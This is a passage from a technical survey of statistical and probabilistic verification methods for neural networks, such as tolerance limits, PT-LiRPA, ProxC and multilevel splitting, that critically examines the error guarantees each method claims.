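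Li and colleagues (2026) use samples to decide where to divide the space, and try to put the cuts closer to the boundary. They draw random inputs, keep mostly those whose outputs are near the boundary, and fit a *regression tree*, which splits the region into boxes whose inputs give similar outputs. CROWN then checks each box. An unlucky sample can lead to poor cuts and a wider range, but not to a false bound.

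They compared this method with ProbStar, which tracks how each linear piece of a network transforms the input distribution. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the new method left a gap of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar left 4.6 to 12.0 points after 145 to 747 seconds, but it ran on a CPU while the new method used a GPU. The new method was also faster when neither tool ran in parallel.

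A basic branch-and-bound method timed out after two hours on all nine networks. Li and colleagues cite Boetius and colleagues for this baseline, but the baseline always splits the longest side of a box, a rule that Boetius and colleagues found less effective in practice than the one they used.

The remaining gaps are large partly because of how the runs ended. The original algorithm stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen limit. In the experiments, Li and colleagues stopped it when no single undecided box had a probability above the limit. The bounds are still valid under this rule, but the limit no longer caps the gap between them. With a limit of 10⁻⁵, a gap of 7.6 points means that more than 7,600 boxes were still undecided.

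Li and colleagues also tested a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. In four tests, the gaps were 65, 27, 23 and 8 percentage points after 13 to 34 seconds. ProbStar's gaps were larger in every test, ranging from 36 to 83 points. For the first test, 100 random draws and Hoeffding's inequality would give a 99% confidence interval 33 points wide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the computation their method needs still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

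### When the input distribution is uncertain

All these results assume that the tester knows the input distribution D exactly. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) motivates its method with the example of a sensor whose error is Gaussian, with a mean and variance known only to lie within certain ranges. A *probability box* describes this kind of uncertainty by giving lower and upper limits on the probability that a variable falls below each value. For a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1 and a mean between −0.1 and 0.1, the probability of a value below zero is between 46% and 54%.

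The method carries such limits through the network and produces bounds on p that hold for every distribution the box allows. Goubault and Putot report a better trade-off between tightness and running time than related tools did on benchmarks that included ACAS Xu. A wide range can now come from an uncertain input distribution or a loose calculation.

Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) address the second cause in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*. They run the network on points that cover the probability box and prove bounds on the error when the covering is dense enough. On ACAS Xu, they used this both to verify networks and to estimate how much of the earlier method's range came from loose calculation. Dense coverings also need exponentially more points as the number of inputs grows.

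The dependence between inputs may also be uncertain. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time, the probability that both fail at once could be anywhere from 0 to 1%. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends the approach to such cases by tracking limits on the dependence as well as on each variable. It shows how to derive sound bounds on the probability of a linear safety property, but leaves implementation and benchmark tests to future work.

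## Inferring a whole region's behaviour from sampled points

Branch and bound labels a box safe only after proving that every input in it is safe, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Several methods skip this proof and instead run the network on random points from a region. If those points are safe, the methods draw a conclusion about the whole region. The theorems supporting this inference cover all but a small fraction of the region, and that fraction can contain a violation.

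### Tolerance limits

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs from D and records the largest output, M. Let t be the level that outputs exceed with probability θ. M is below t only if all n outputs are, which has probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Therefore

Pr[at most a fraction θ of outputs exceed M] ≥ 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

Statisticians call M a *tolerance limit*, and Samuel Wilks published results on such limits in 1942. With 4,603 draws, the tester can say with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of outputs exceed M. The zero-violation rule needs the same number of draws, but it requires the tester to fix the limit beforehand instead of taking it from the data.

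A range with two ends needs more draws than a single bound, because outputs can fall below the smallest sampled value as well as above the largest. After n draws, the probability that more than a fraction θ of outputs falls outside the range is (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + (n − 1)θ). For θ = 0.001 and 4,603 draws, this is 5.6%, compared with 1% for a single bound. About 6,640 draws reduce it to 1%.

### A violation in the missing fraction

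Consider a network with one input x, uniform between 0 and 1. Its s(x) equals x − 2 except in a triangular peak centred on x = 0.7 and only 0.00002 wide at its base. Outside the peak, the property holds comfortably. A few neurons are enough to produce the peak.

| Part of the region | Output s(x) | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the peak | −2 to −1 | 99.998% |
| Lower half of the peak | −1.3 to 0 | 0.001% |
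| Upper half of the peak | 0 to 1.3 | 0.001% |

In about 91% of runs, none of the 4,603 draws lands on the peak, and the largest sampled output is typically about −1.0002. The tolerance limit is correct in these runs, since far less than 0.1% of outputs exceed it. But the limit bounds only the fraction of outputs that exceed M, not how far they exceed it, and the true maximum is 1.3, so it would be wrong to conclude that the region is safe.

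### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, introduced PT-LiRPA, which uses sampled ranges inside verifiers such as CROWN. These verifiers need a range for the input of every hidden neuron. In most networks the neurons are *ReLUs*, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The range determines how the verifier treats each one:

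- If the whole range is below zero, the verifier replaces the neuron with zero.
- If the whole range is above zero, the neuron passes its input on unchanged.
- If the range [l, u] includes zero, the verifier bounds the neuron from above by the straight line that rises from 0 at l to u at u.

Narrower ranges bring the line closer to the neuron's true output, so the final bound is tighter. Deterministic verifiers compute ranges that are certain to contain every value but are often too wide. PT-LiRPA instead starts from the smallest and largest values found by running the network on random inputs from the region. In a small example in the paper, the network's true output range is −33 to 18.9. CROWN gives −42 to 24.3 with its usual ranges and −34.4 to 24.2 with ranges from 10,000 samples.

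A sampled range can be too narrow but never too wide. If a hidden neuron's input is the one-dimensional function above, that input is never positive in most runs of 4,603 samples. The verifier then replaces the neuron with zero, so the network it analyses lacks the peak.

The paper's first theorem uses tolerance limits. For a network with m neurons, it requires a total of

n ≥ m · ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / ln(1 − θ/m)

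draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier's linear lower bound on the output then holds for all but a fraction θ of the region. If this bound rules out a violation, the user can conclude that p is at most θ.

This method takes far more samples than necessary to reach that conclusion. With θ = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and 2,048 neurons, the formula requires about 51 billion draws, while 4,603 tests of the network's final output, with no failures, support the same claim. The theorem's proof also applies the one-sided formula to ranges with two ends, so the number of draws needed is actually somewhat higher.

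### What the 99% attaches to

A second theorem in the paper aims at every input in the region. It widens each sampled range, using *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be a neuron's two smallest sampled values. The new lower end is

Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − γ)⁻ᵃ − 1),

where γ is the permitted error probability for one end of the range, and a describes how quickly values thin out near the minimum. The method estimates a from the sample and widens the upper end in the same way. By the union bound, the ranges of all m neurons contain every possible value with probability at least 1 − 2mγ.

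The reported "at least 99%" is the probability, over the certifier's draws, that every range is wide enough throughout the region. When that is true, a "robust" verdict holds for every input there.

Unlike the first theorem, this one assumes that the probability of a value lying within a small distance of the minimum follows a power law. The sample must also be large enough to show it. The one-dimensional example breaks this second condition. When the draws miss the peak, they look exactly like draws from x − 2, for which a is 1. With γ = 0.01, the formula then widens the range by about 0.02, which is 99 times the gap between the two largest values. This puts the maximum near −0.98 when the true value is 1.3, and it happens in about 91% of runs. Drawing far more samples would reveal this peak but would miss a narrower one. Extreme value theory describes the limit as n grows and gives no proven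 error bound for a particular n, so the all-inputs verdict is an uncontrolled estimate by the definitions used here.

The formula also seems to contain an error. Under the paper's power-law assumption, the exponent should be −1/a instead of −a. The printed version has an actual confidence of (1 − γ)^(a²) for each end. The printed and corrected versions agree when a = 1. For a neuron that depends linearly on two inputs and has its minimum at a corner of the region, a is 2, and a stated confidence of 99% is actually 96%. With ten inputs, a is 10 and the actual confidence is 37%.

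The paper's small example contains three ranges that are too narrow. The first hidden neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂, which reaches 7 in the region, but its widened range ends at 6.99. A neuron in the second hidden layer reaches 20, but its widened range ends at 19.92. Marzari and colleagues point out a similar miss for the network's output, where the widened range ends at 18.83 but the true maximum is 18.89. They therefore argue for combining sampling with bound propagation, whose looser bounds can make up for such misses. In the example, the combined method gives an upper bound of 24.3, which is above the true maximum.

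The experiments also may not have reached the stated confidence. For a network with 2,048 neurons, 1 − 2mγ is at least 99% only if γ is at most 0.0000024. In the paper's test on a network of this size, the sampled bounds became looser than those of α-CROWN, an improved version of CROWN, once γ fell below 0.005. The bounds are widened by an amount roughly proportional to 1/γ, so the required γ would widen them about 2,000 times as much as γ = 0.005 does. Yet the paper reports better results than α-CROWN on the same network at a stated confidence of 99%.

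One possible explanation is that the runs used γ = 0.01, which the paper describes in its first experiment as ensuring 99% confidence in the final results. The error probabilities for 2,048 neurons would then add up to 41, and a union bound gives no guarantee when that sum exceeds 1.

When the verifier can't decide, it splits the region and samples new ranges for each part. Each part adds another 2m chances of error, but the stated confidence covers only one set of 2m.

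### PT-LiRPA's benchmark results

Marzari and colleagues added sampled ranges to α,β-CROWN, a leading deterministic verifier, and ran the original and modified versions on four benchmarks from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. They used 350,000 samples. The table shows how many properties each version reported as safe, unsafe and unknown.

| Benchmark | Deterministic | Time | With sampled ranges | Time |
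|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 26 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 15 / 17 / 0 | 90 s | 15 / 17 / 0 | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10 with bias-field changes | 69 / 1 / 2 | 1,554 s | 71 / 1 / 0 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 15 / 3 / 6 | 1,430 s | 21 / 3 / 0 | 426 s |

Sampling returned "safe" for all eight properties that the deterministic verifier left open, and it took less than a third of the time on the two image benchmarks. A false "safe" could have been detected only on the 24 properties known to be unsafe. None appears in the totals, but 24 cases are too few to check a 1% error rate, and the tool also searches for violations with an ordinary attack before it relies on the sampled ranges.

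The paper also reports the largest perturbation radius that each method could certify. On seven image classifiers, using ten images for each, PT-LiRPA certified 1.6 to 3.6 times CROWN's radius. On three of these classifiers, it certified 1.4 to 1.9 times the radius of newer deterministic verifiers. Deterministic verifiers are conservative, so some of this gain may be real. But a larger radius is only better if the network is robust everywhere within it, and the paper doesn't check this with an exact method. Its only exact comparison on a realistic network used one image at a fixed radius. In that test, PT-LiRPA's bounds contained the true range of all ten outputs.

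### Mapping safe regions by sampling

An earlier paper from the same group, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), applies tolerance limits to the whole input space of a small network. Its tool, ε-ProVe, divides the space as branch and bound does, but classifies each box by sampling. If every sampled point in a box is safe, the tool adds the box to its list of safe regions. If the results are mixed, it splits the box, unless the box has already reached the minimum size ε.

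For a list of at most m boxes, the theorem requires

n ≥ ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)) / ln(1 − θ)

samples per box. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction θ of the points in the listed regions are then violations. For 1,000 boxes with θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, each box needs about 11,500 samples, only two and a half times as many as a single box would.

The user must choose n before knowing how many boxes the tool will return. A cautious choice of m would also count the boxes the tool tests and then splits, since every test is another chance to accept a bad box by luck.

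The paper's second guarantee is that the listed regions have a total volume close to that of all the safe points, provided that boxes with sides several times ε can cover those points. If the safe points are more scattered, the tool may miss much of the safe volume. Even with both guarantees, a listed box can contain violations, so a controller that stays inside the "safe" regions can still encounter one.

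### Fitting a set or a simpler model to the samples

One of the two methods in the SAVER toolbox resizes a set until it just contains every sampled output. It measures each output's *signed distance* from the edge of the set, which is negative inside and positive outside, and moves the edge by the largest distance in the sample. This distance is a tolerance limit, so 6,905 draws would be enough to show with 99.9% confidence that the set contains a new output with probability at least 0.999, even though the tester adjusts the set after seeing the data. SAVER requires 12,510 draws because it uses a more general theorem from *scenario optimisation*.

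Scenario optimisation fits v adjustable numbers to a sample so that a constraint holds at every sampled point. If the problem is convex, which broadly means that it has no false optima, the fitted solution satisfies the constraint on all but a fraction θ of new inputs, with confidence 1 − δ, when

n ≥ (1/θ) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/δ) + v).

The number of draws needed rises with v because a more flexible fit can match the sample without matching the rest of the region. SAVER adjusts only one number, the position of the edge.

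In one experiment, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, with random noise added to each image. They required the aircraft to be within one metre of the centreline after 100 metres, with probability 0.9. Neither of SAVER's methods could establish this, so scenario optimisation widened the limit to 2.25 metres and the method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality widened it to 1.9 metres.

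The narrower limit contains 90% of the sampled positions, but the sample size allows an error of 0.1 in the estimated distribution. At 99.9% confidence, the true probability that a position falls within the limit is therefore only known to be at least 0.8. To guarantee 0.9, the tester would have to allow for the error by widening the limit until it contains every sample.

DeepPAC, a tool for testing image classifiers, uses scenario optimisation to fit a simple model of the network. In the basic version of this approach, the model is a linear function of the pixels, and the fit minimises λ, the largest gap between model and network at any sampled point. A 784-pixel image gives 786 numbers to fit, which are the 784 pixel weights, a constant and λ. For θ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 1.25 million draws.

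By the theorem, the network then stays within λ of the model on all but 0.1% of the region. A program can easily find the model's highest violation score over the whole region. If that maximum plus λ is below zero, the tester concludes that the classifier is robust. This conclusion is exact for the model, but it may not hold for the network on that same 0.1%.

When the method reaches this conclusion, none of the sampled inputs can have been a violation. The zero-violation rule then bounds p at 0.0000037 from the same 1.25 million draws, which is about 270 times tighter. The linear model isn't needed to bound p, but it can still help a tester in other ways, such as by suggesting where in the region to look for a violation.

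### Certifying from a dataset

In all these methods, the certifier draws its own inputs from a distribution that it knows, such as uniform points in a box or simulated camera noise, and can take as many independent draws as it needs. But nobody can write down the distribution of photographs that users will submit, so a tester making a claim about them has only a dataset and must assume that it represents future inputs.

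Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, use such a dataset to make a claim about a classifier's robustness on future inputs. For each example they record the network's confidence in its prediction and the distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction. A counterexample is an input with confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ. They aim to show that counterexamples are rare for every choice of κ and ρ at once.

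For a single pair chosen beforehand, the zero-violation rule is enough. With θ = δ = 0.01, it requires 459 examples without a counterexample. To cover every pair, the sample has to be an *ε-net*, meaning it contains at least one counterexample for every pair whose counterexamples have a probability of at least θ. If the sample contains no counterexample for a pair, that pair's counterexamples must then have a probability below θ. Whether a random sample is an ε-net depends on how complicated the sets of counterexamples are. Here each set is a corner region in a two-dimensional plot of distance against confidence, however many pixels the images have. The paper's formula gives about 6,820 examples for θ = δ = 0.01, about 15 times as many as for a single pair.

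This bounds the probability that a prediction is both confident and fragile, which can be small just because few predictions are confident. If the network is confident on only 0.5% of inputs, the combined probability is below 1% even if every confident prediction is fragile. Blohm and colleagues therefore divide the bound by a lower bound on the share of confident predictions, which they get from the same sample. If at least 20% of predictions are confident, a combined probability below 1% means that fewer than 5% of confident predictions are fragile.

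The guarantee also depends on how the tester measures the distance. An exact verifier finds the nearest input whose prediction changes, but it is slow. An attack is faster but may miss that input and overestimate the distance. The certificate then bounds how often this attack would succeed on future inputs, and a better attack could succeed more often.

### Guarantees that hold on average

ProxC, which Zargarbashi and colleagues developed to reduce the computation that smoothing certificates need, also depends on a representative dataset. It replaces the certificate with a quick check, called a proxy, that adds noise to an image once and accepts the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class is above a cut-off.

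To set the cut-off, the certifier takes 200 to 500 unlabelled images and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. A false approval, where the proxy approves a prediction that an attacker has changed, can happen only on images without a certificate. The certifier counts how many images without a certificate the proxy would approve, adds one, and divides by the total number of images plus one. It then picks the lowest cut-off that keeps this ratio below a limit.

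If the permitted rate of false approvals is 5%, the limit has to be lower than 5%, because an attacker can also push an image towards approval. For Gaussian noise, the smoothing theorem gives a limit of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. With 500 calibration images, the ratio can't go below 1/501, or 0.2%, so the proxy can't approve any images at r = 0.75. This would explain why the paper lists no result for the basic method at that radius. A version that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image can approve 38.9% of images at the same radius.

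The resulting guarantee is *marginal*, meaning that the probability of a false approval is at most 5% when averaged over the random choice of the calibration images, the future image and the noise. Unlike ordinary smoothing, which limits the error probability to at most δ for each individual image, ProxC gives no per-image guarantee. If 1% of future images are of a rare kind, the proxy could falsely approve every one of them and still meet the 5% limit. The paper acknowledges that the false-approval rate can exceed the limit for rare classes.

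The average also includes images that the proxy rejects, so the false-approval rate is higher among approved images alone. On ImageNet at r = 0.14, ProxC approved 56% of images. If 5% of all images were falsely approved, they would make up almost 9% of approvals. The measured rate was 2.3% of all images, or about 4% of approvals.

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so it has no δ for the particular set a company uses. With 500 calibration images and no attacker, the limit is the full 5%, and the cut-off allows 24 uncertified images to pass. For about 47% of such calibration sets, the true rate at which uncertified images pass is above 5%, though usually only slightly, and larger sets reduce the variation. In one ImageNet test at r = 0, the measured false-approval rate was 5.8%, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

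The guarantee covers an attacker who alters images within the radius, but only if the original images come from the same distribution as the calibration set. An attacker who can submit any photograph breaks this condition by searching for one that the proxy wrongly approves, and can then use it repeatedly.

The paper suggests ProxC for work that can tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full smoothing certificate. In the second case, the system runs the certificate as a fallback, only on images that the proxy rejects. On ImageNet at r = 0.14, this combination approved 72% of images and took an average of 829 passes through the network per image, compared with 2,000 for smoothing alone. The proxy alone took 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label. The fallback doesn't remove the proxy's false approvals, because the system never runs the certificate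 on images that the proxy approves.

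## Multilevel splitting for very rare violations

If a network breaks a property on one input in a billion, plain random testing needs billions of draws to find a violation. *Adaptive multilevel splitting* needs far fewer because it uses the violation score s(x) as well as each test's yes/no result. An input that scores −0.1 is closer to a violation than one that scores −5, and the method moves its samples step by step towards higher scores. Webb and colleagues used it for the estimates that Baluta and colleagues criticised as unsound. A later variant, Last Particle, has a proven failure probability δ, but the proof assumes that the samples move ideally.

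### How splitting works

The method places levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K between ordinary scores and zero, and writes the violation probability as a product:

p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] · Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] · … · Pr[s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_K].

If the levels are close together, no factor is very small, and a modest sample can estimate each one. Webb and colleagues choose the levels as the method runs:

1. Draw N inputs from D and compute their scores.
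2. Set the next level so that a fraction ρ of the samples, typically the top tenth, scores at or above it. If that level would be above zero, use zero. Record the fraction of samples at or above the level.
3. Discard the other samples and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Refresh each copy with M moves of a *Markov chain*, a random walk in which each move depends only on the current position. Each move proposes a small random change to the input. If D is uniform, the chain accepts the change whenever the new score is still at or above the level. Otherwise the input stays where it is.
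5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded fractions.

Suppose the method keeps the top tenth of the samples four times in a row, and 30% of the next set violate the property. The estimated probability of a violation is then 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 0.00003.

With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, each refresh takes ten million network evaluations. Estimating a violation probability of 10⁻⁹ requires eight refreshes, or 80 million evaluations. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion draws to estimate it to within 10%.

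If the property can't be violated, the levels rise more and more slowly and never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a preset value, P_min, and report an estimate of zero. In one experiment they set P_min to e⁻²⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

### Tests on small and large networks

The main test was the collision-detection benchmark, whose network has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Splitting found violations of all 172 violable properties, including the 8 that ten billion plain draws had missed. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for a plain run.

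Both methods also returned zero for the 328 properties that can't be violated, but this was guaranteed, because a positive estimate requires a sample that violates the property. Only the 172 successes are informative. If those 172 properties were a random sample of violable properties, the zero-violation rule would put the miss rate below 2.6% at 99% confidence. That bound would apply only to similar properties of similarly small networks.

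On the two-million-parameter image classifier, memory limits allowed only 300 samples at a time, but the splitting estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible. Each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while plain sampling took about an hour for five million samples.

The accuracy depended on the settings. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many input values as MNIST digits, needed longer Markov chains. Keeping a larger fraction of the samples at each level should reduce the variance in theory, but in practice it biased the estimates. The researchers found this by comparing splitting with plain sampling, a check that isn't possible when violations are too rare for plain sampling to find.

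In another experiment, they followed an MNIST classifier while a training method made it more robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The estimated violation probability at radius 0.2 fell during training, but at radius 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the data. The deterministic method they used for comparison ran out of memory at both radii.

They call the share of images with an estimate of zero an upper bound on the share of truly robust images. This is always correct for the tested images, because splitting can't find a violation where none exists. They also call it the share of images whose violation probability is below P_min, but this is an uncontrolled estimate.

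### Why the estimate has no error bound

When the method stops, only the estimate is known to be below P_min, and p itself may be much larger than the estimate. Webb and colleagues justify stopping by pointing out that the estimate could only fall further if the run continued.

They also cite a theorem that the estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many runs equals p. The theorem assumes that the scores have a continuous distribution and that each refresh draws perfectly from D restricted to scores above the level, which they acknowledge real Markov chains do not do. Even an unbiased estimate can have a large error. For example, a single plain draw, reported as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, is an unbiased estimate of p.

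The following constructed example shows how splitting can fail. A network has one input x, uniform between 0 and 1, and its score is s(x) = 10⁻⁹ − x almost everywhere. Violations occur next to x = 0, with probability 10⁻⁹. They also occur in a steep-sided pocket around x = 0.6, with probability 10⁻⁶, and the scores around the pocket do not indicate that it exists. The true p is about 10⁻⁶. Splitting starts with 10,000 samples, and each Markov chain move changes x by at most 0.1.

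In 99% of runs, no starting sample lands in the pocket. All surviving samples then lie below about 0.1, too far from the pocket for any move to reach it. These runs end with estimates near 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low.

In the other 1% of runs, a starting sample lands in the pocket. It survives every level, and the method keeps copying it, so the final estimate is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. The average over many runs is still about 10⁻⁶, although nearly every run gives an estimate that is far too low.

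Repeating the run doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Webb and colleagues ran each estimate 30 times and plotted error bars of three standard errors, which were so short they were barely visible. In the constructed example, all 30 runs miss the pocket about 74% of the time. When they all miss it and the chains mix well near x = 0, the estimates vary by only about 9% from run to run, and the error bars extend about 5% on either side of a value a thousand times too small.

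Perfect refreshes would find the pocket however far it is from the other samples, which short moves can't do. After three levels, the permitted region consists of the inputs below 0.001 and the pocket. The pocket makes up about 0.1% of that region, so about ten of the 10,000 refreshed samples would land in it.

### Last Particle: replacing one sample at a time

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test with a stated δ. Its method, Last Particle, keeps N samples, or particles. At each step it discards the particle with the lowest score and replaces it with one that scores higher. If the lowest score rises above zero, the method does not certify the network. If this hasn't happened after m steps, it certifies that p is below θ.

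The proof measures how rare a score level L is by

Λ(L) = −ln Pr[s(X) > L],

where X is a random input from D. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the rarity of a random input's score follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The lowest of N such values is also exponential, with mean 1/N.

The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the survivors' rarities exceed the discarded particle's by amounts that are again exponential with mean 1. An ideal replacement's rarity exceeds it by an amount with the same distribution. Each step therefore raises the rarity of the lowest score by an independent exponential amount with mean 1/N. These successive rarities are spaced like the arrivals in a *Poisson process*, the standard model of events that occur at random at a constant rate.

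Violations begin where the rarity reaches ln(1/p). The number of steps before the lowest score gets there has a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/p), which gives

Pr[certify] = Pr[a Poisson variable with mean N·ln(1/p) is at least m].

This probability falls as p rises, so among networks with p ≥ θ, a false certificate is most likely when p = θ. The tester chooses the smallest m that keeps this maximum probability at or below δ.

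For two particles and θ = 10⁻¹⁰, the Poisson mean is 46.05. The probability of a false certificate is 1.01% with 63 steps and 0.71% with 64, so δ = 0.01 requires 64 steps. Each replacement takes about 50 network evaluations, for a total of about 3,200. The zero-violation rule would require about 46 billion tests without a violation to support the same claim.

The paper's formula for this probability seems to contain a misprint. It integrates tᵐe⁻ᵗ, but the density of a sum of m exponential variables contains tᵐ⁻¹. With the printed exponent, the limit would be 63 steps, which gives an error just above the permitted 1%. The paper's table of step limits gives 64, so the misprint doesn't seem to have affected the calculations.

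A network that never violates the property always passes, but one with p slightly below θ usually fails. The table shows the effect of more particles when θ = 10⁻¹⁰ and δ = 0.01. The step limits are from the paper. The other columns are calculations that assume 50 evaluations per step and ideal replacements.

| Particles | Step limit m | Network evaluations | p at which half of runs certify |
|---|---|---|---|
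| 2 | 64 | 3,200 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 267 | 13,350 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 512 | 25,600 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹² |

With two particles, a network has an even chance of passing only if its violation probability is thousands of times below θ. Some good networks therefore fail to get a certificate, but the probability of a false certificate doesn't rise.

The step limit grows only with the logarithm of 1/θ. With two particles, lowering θ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ raises the limit from 64 to 167. Tit and colleagues estimate that their method needs four orders of magnitude less computation than Webb and colleagues' method. Much of that reduction comes from using 2 particles instead of about 1,000, and about 50 chain moves per refresh instead of 1,000. The shorter chains make ideal replacements less likely.

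### The assumption of ideal replacements

Nobody can sample directly from D restricted to high scores on a real network, so Last Particle copies a randomly chosen surviving particle and applies t Markov chain moves to the copy. With two particles, only one survives, so every replacement starts at the survivor's position.

Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution of the levels approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as t grows, if the proposed moves can reach the whole region with sufficient probability. The false-certificate formula is therefore exact for ideal replacements but only asymptotically correct for real ones.

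The theorem gives no useful value of t. Its proof relies on moves that propose a fresh draw from D, independent of the starting point. Such a draw helps only if it scores above the current level, and near the threshold in the example the probability of that is about 10⁻¹⁰. The proven chain length would therefore be billions of moves per step, which takes as much computation as plain testing.

The guarantee needs an assumption, however it is proved. Suppose a network never violates the property and Last Particle certifies it after about 3,200 evaluations. Now suppose we divide the input region into ten billion parts of equal probability, choose one at random, and alter the network so that every input in that part is a violation. Then p equals θ. The probability that any of the 3,200 evaluations hits the altered part is at most 0.00000032. If none does, the method gets the same scores as it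 did for the original network and issues a false certificate.

By this argument, any method that only runs the network and assumes nothing about its scores needs on the order of 1/θ evaluations to keep the false-certificate rate at 1% for every possible network. Last Particle can use far fewer only if the scores guide the chains towards the violations.

When the scores do this, the stated δ can be accurate. One test used Gaussian inputs and a linear score, which has a single uphill direction and no separate pockets. With p exactly at the threshold and δ = 0.05, two particles gave false certificates in 2.6% to 4.1% of runs, depending on the chain length, and 20 or 100 particles gave them in 3.3% to 5.2%. Each setting had 1,000 runs, so the highest rates are consistent with a true rate of 5%.

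### Comparison with ERAN

Tit and colleagues compared Last Particle with a complete version of the deterministic verifier ERAN on five properties of 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They used two particles, 40 chain moves per step and θ = 10⁻⁵⁰.

ERAN proved 107 of the 225 cases safe, and Last Particle certified all 107. ERAN found that the property did not hold in 112 cases, but Last Particle certified 9 of them. ERAN gave no answer in the other 6, of which Last Particle certified 2 and rejected 4. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions.

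Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a θ that was not low enough. If p was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in these cases, the certificates were correct about p even though violations existed. But violations that rare seem unlikely, because a cube-shaped region with that probability would have sides of only 10⁻¹⁰ of the input range, which is finer than 32-bit numbers can usually resolve.

The Markov chains may instead have failed to reach the violations. This experiment used δ = 0.001, so with ideal replacements the expected number of false certificates among 112 networks with p above θ would be at most about 0.1. The agreement between repetitions doesn't show which explanation is right, because chains can miss the same region every time. Plain random tests on the nine cases could have helped decide, since even one violation in a few million draws would have all but ruled out p < 10⁻⁵⁰.

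On MNIST, with θ = 10⁻³⁵ and pixel changes of up to 0.1, Last Particle certified 85% of images in about a second each. DeepPoly, an incomplete deterministic verifier, certified 22%. The true share of robust images lies between these figures, because Last Particle certifies every robust image and DeepPoly certifies only robust ones. On ImageNet, with θ = 10⁻¹⁵, Last Particle used about 1,000 to 1,500 evaluations per image and certified 50% to 81% of images, depending on the network and radius.

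### Better moves and learned scores

The earlier methods use only the network's outputs, but most testers can also compute the *gradient*, which shows how the score changes with each input value. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the gradient to propose moves towards higher scores. It also replaces the sharp levels with a smooth weight, e^(−βV(x)), where V(x) is how far the score is below zero. At β = 0 every input has weight 1. As β grows, inputs with scores further below zero lose weight faster, until only violations count.

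They compared the methods on a linear model with a known violation probability. At p = 10⁻¹², the gradient-based samplers were clearly more accurate for the same amount of computation, even when each gradient counted as two network evaluations. At p = 10⁻⁶, the advantage was smaller and disappeared as the number of evaluations grew.

The paper proves that its estimator is unbiased, but it also notes that rare-event methods tend to underestimate. Most estimates are low, and a few very high ones bring the average up to the true value, as in the constructed example. Gradients help a sample move uphill from its current position, but they don't direct it towards a separate pocket of violations.

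Engineers have long used splitting, which they call *subset simulation*, to estimate how often structures fail, and they have met the same problem. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) constructs counterexamples to examine the method's limits. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, report that chains can get stuck in one area when there are several separate failure regions. Their variant keeps samples in several directions at every level, which should reduce the risk of losing a region the samples have begun to approach, but it can still miss a region that no sample has come near.

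Researchers have also begun to apply splitting to language models, where the distance to a violation has no obvious definition. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) runs splitting on the model's internal activations, which produced fewer estimates of zero than the alternatives. The paper also proposes a loss function that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. This helps researchers compare methods on known cases, but it doesn't bound the error on a new one.

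In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the violation score with a measure of how close an input's learned representation is to those of known failures. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the running estimate never exceeds 1/δ times the corresponding true probability, even if the tester stops early. They call this bound an "upper envelope".

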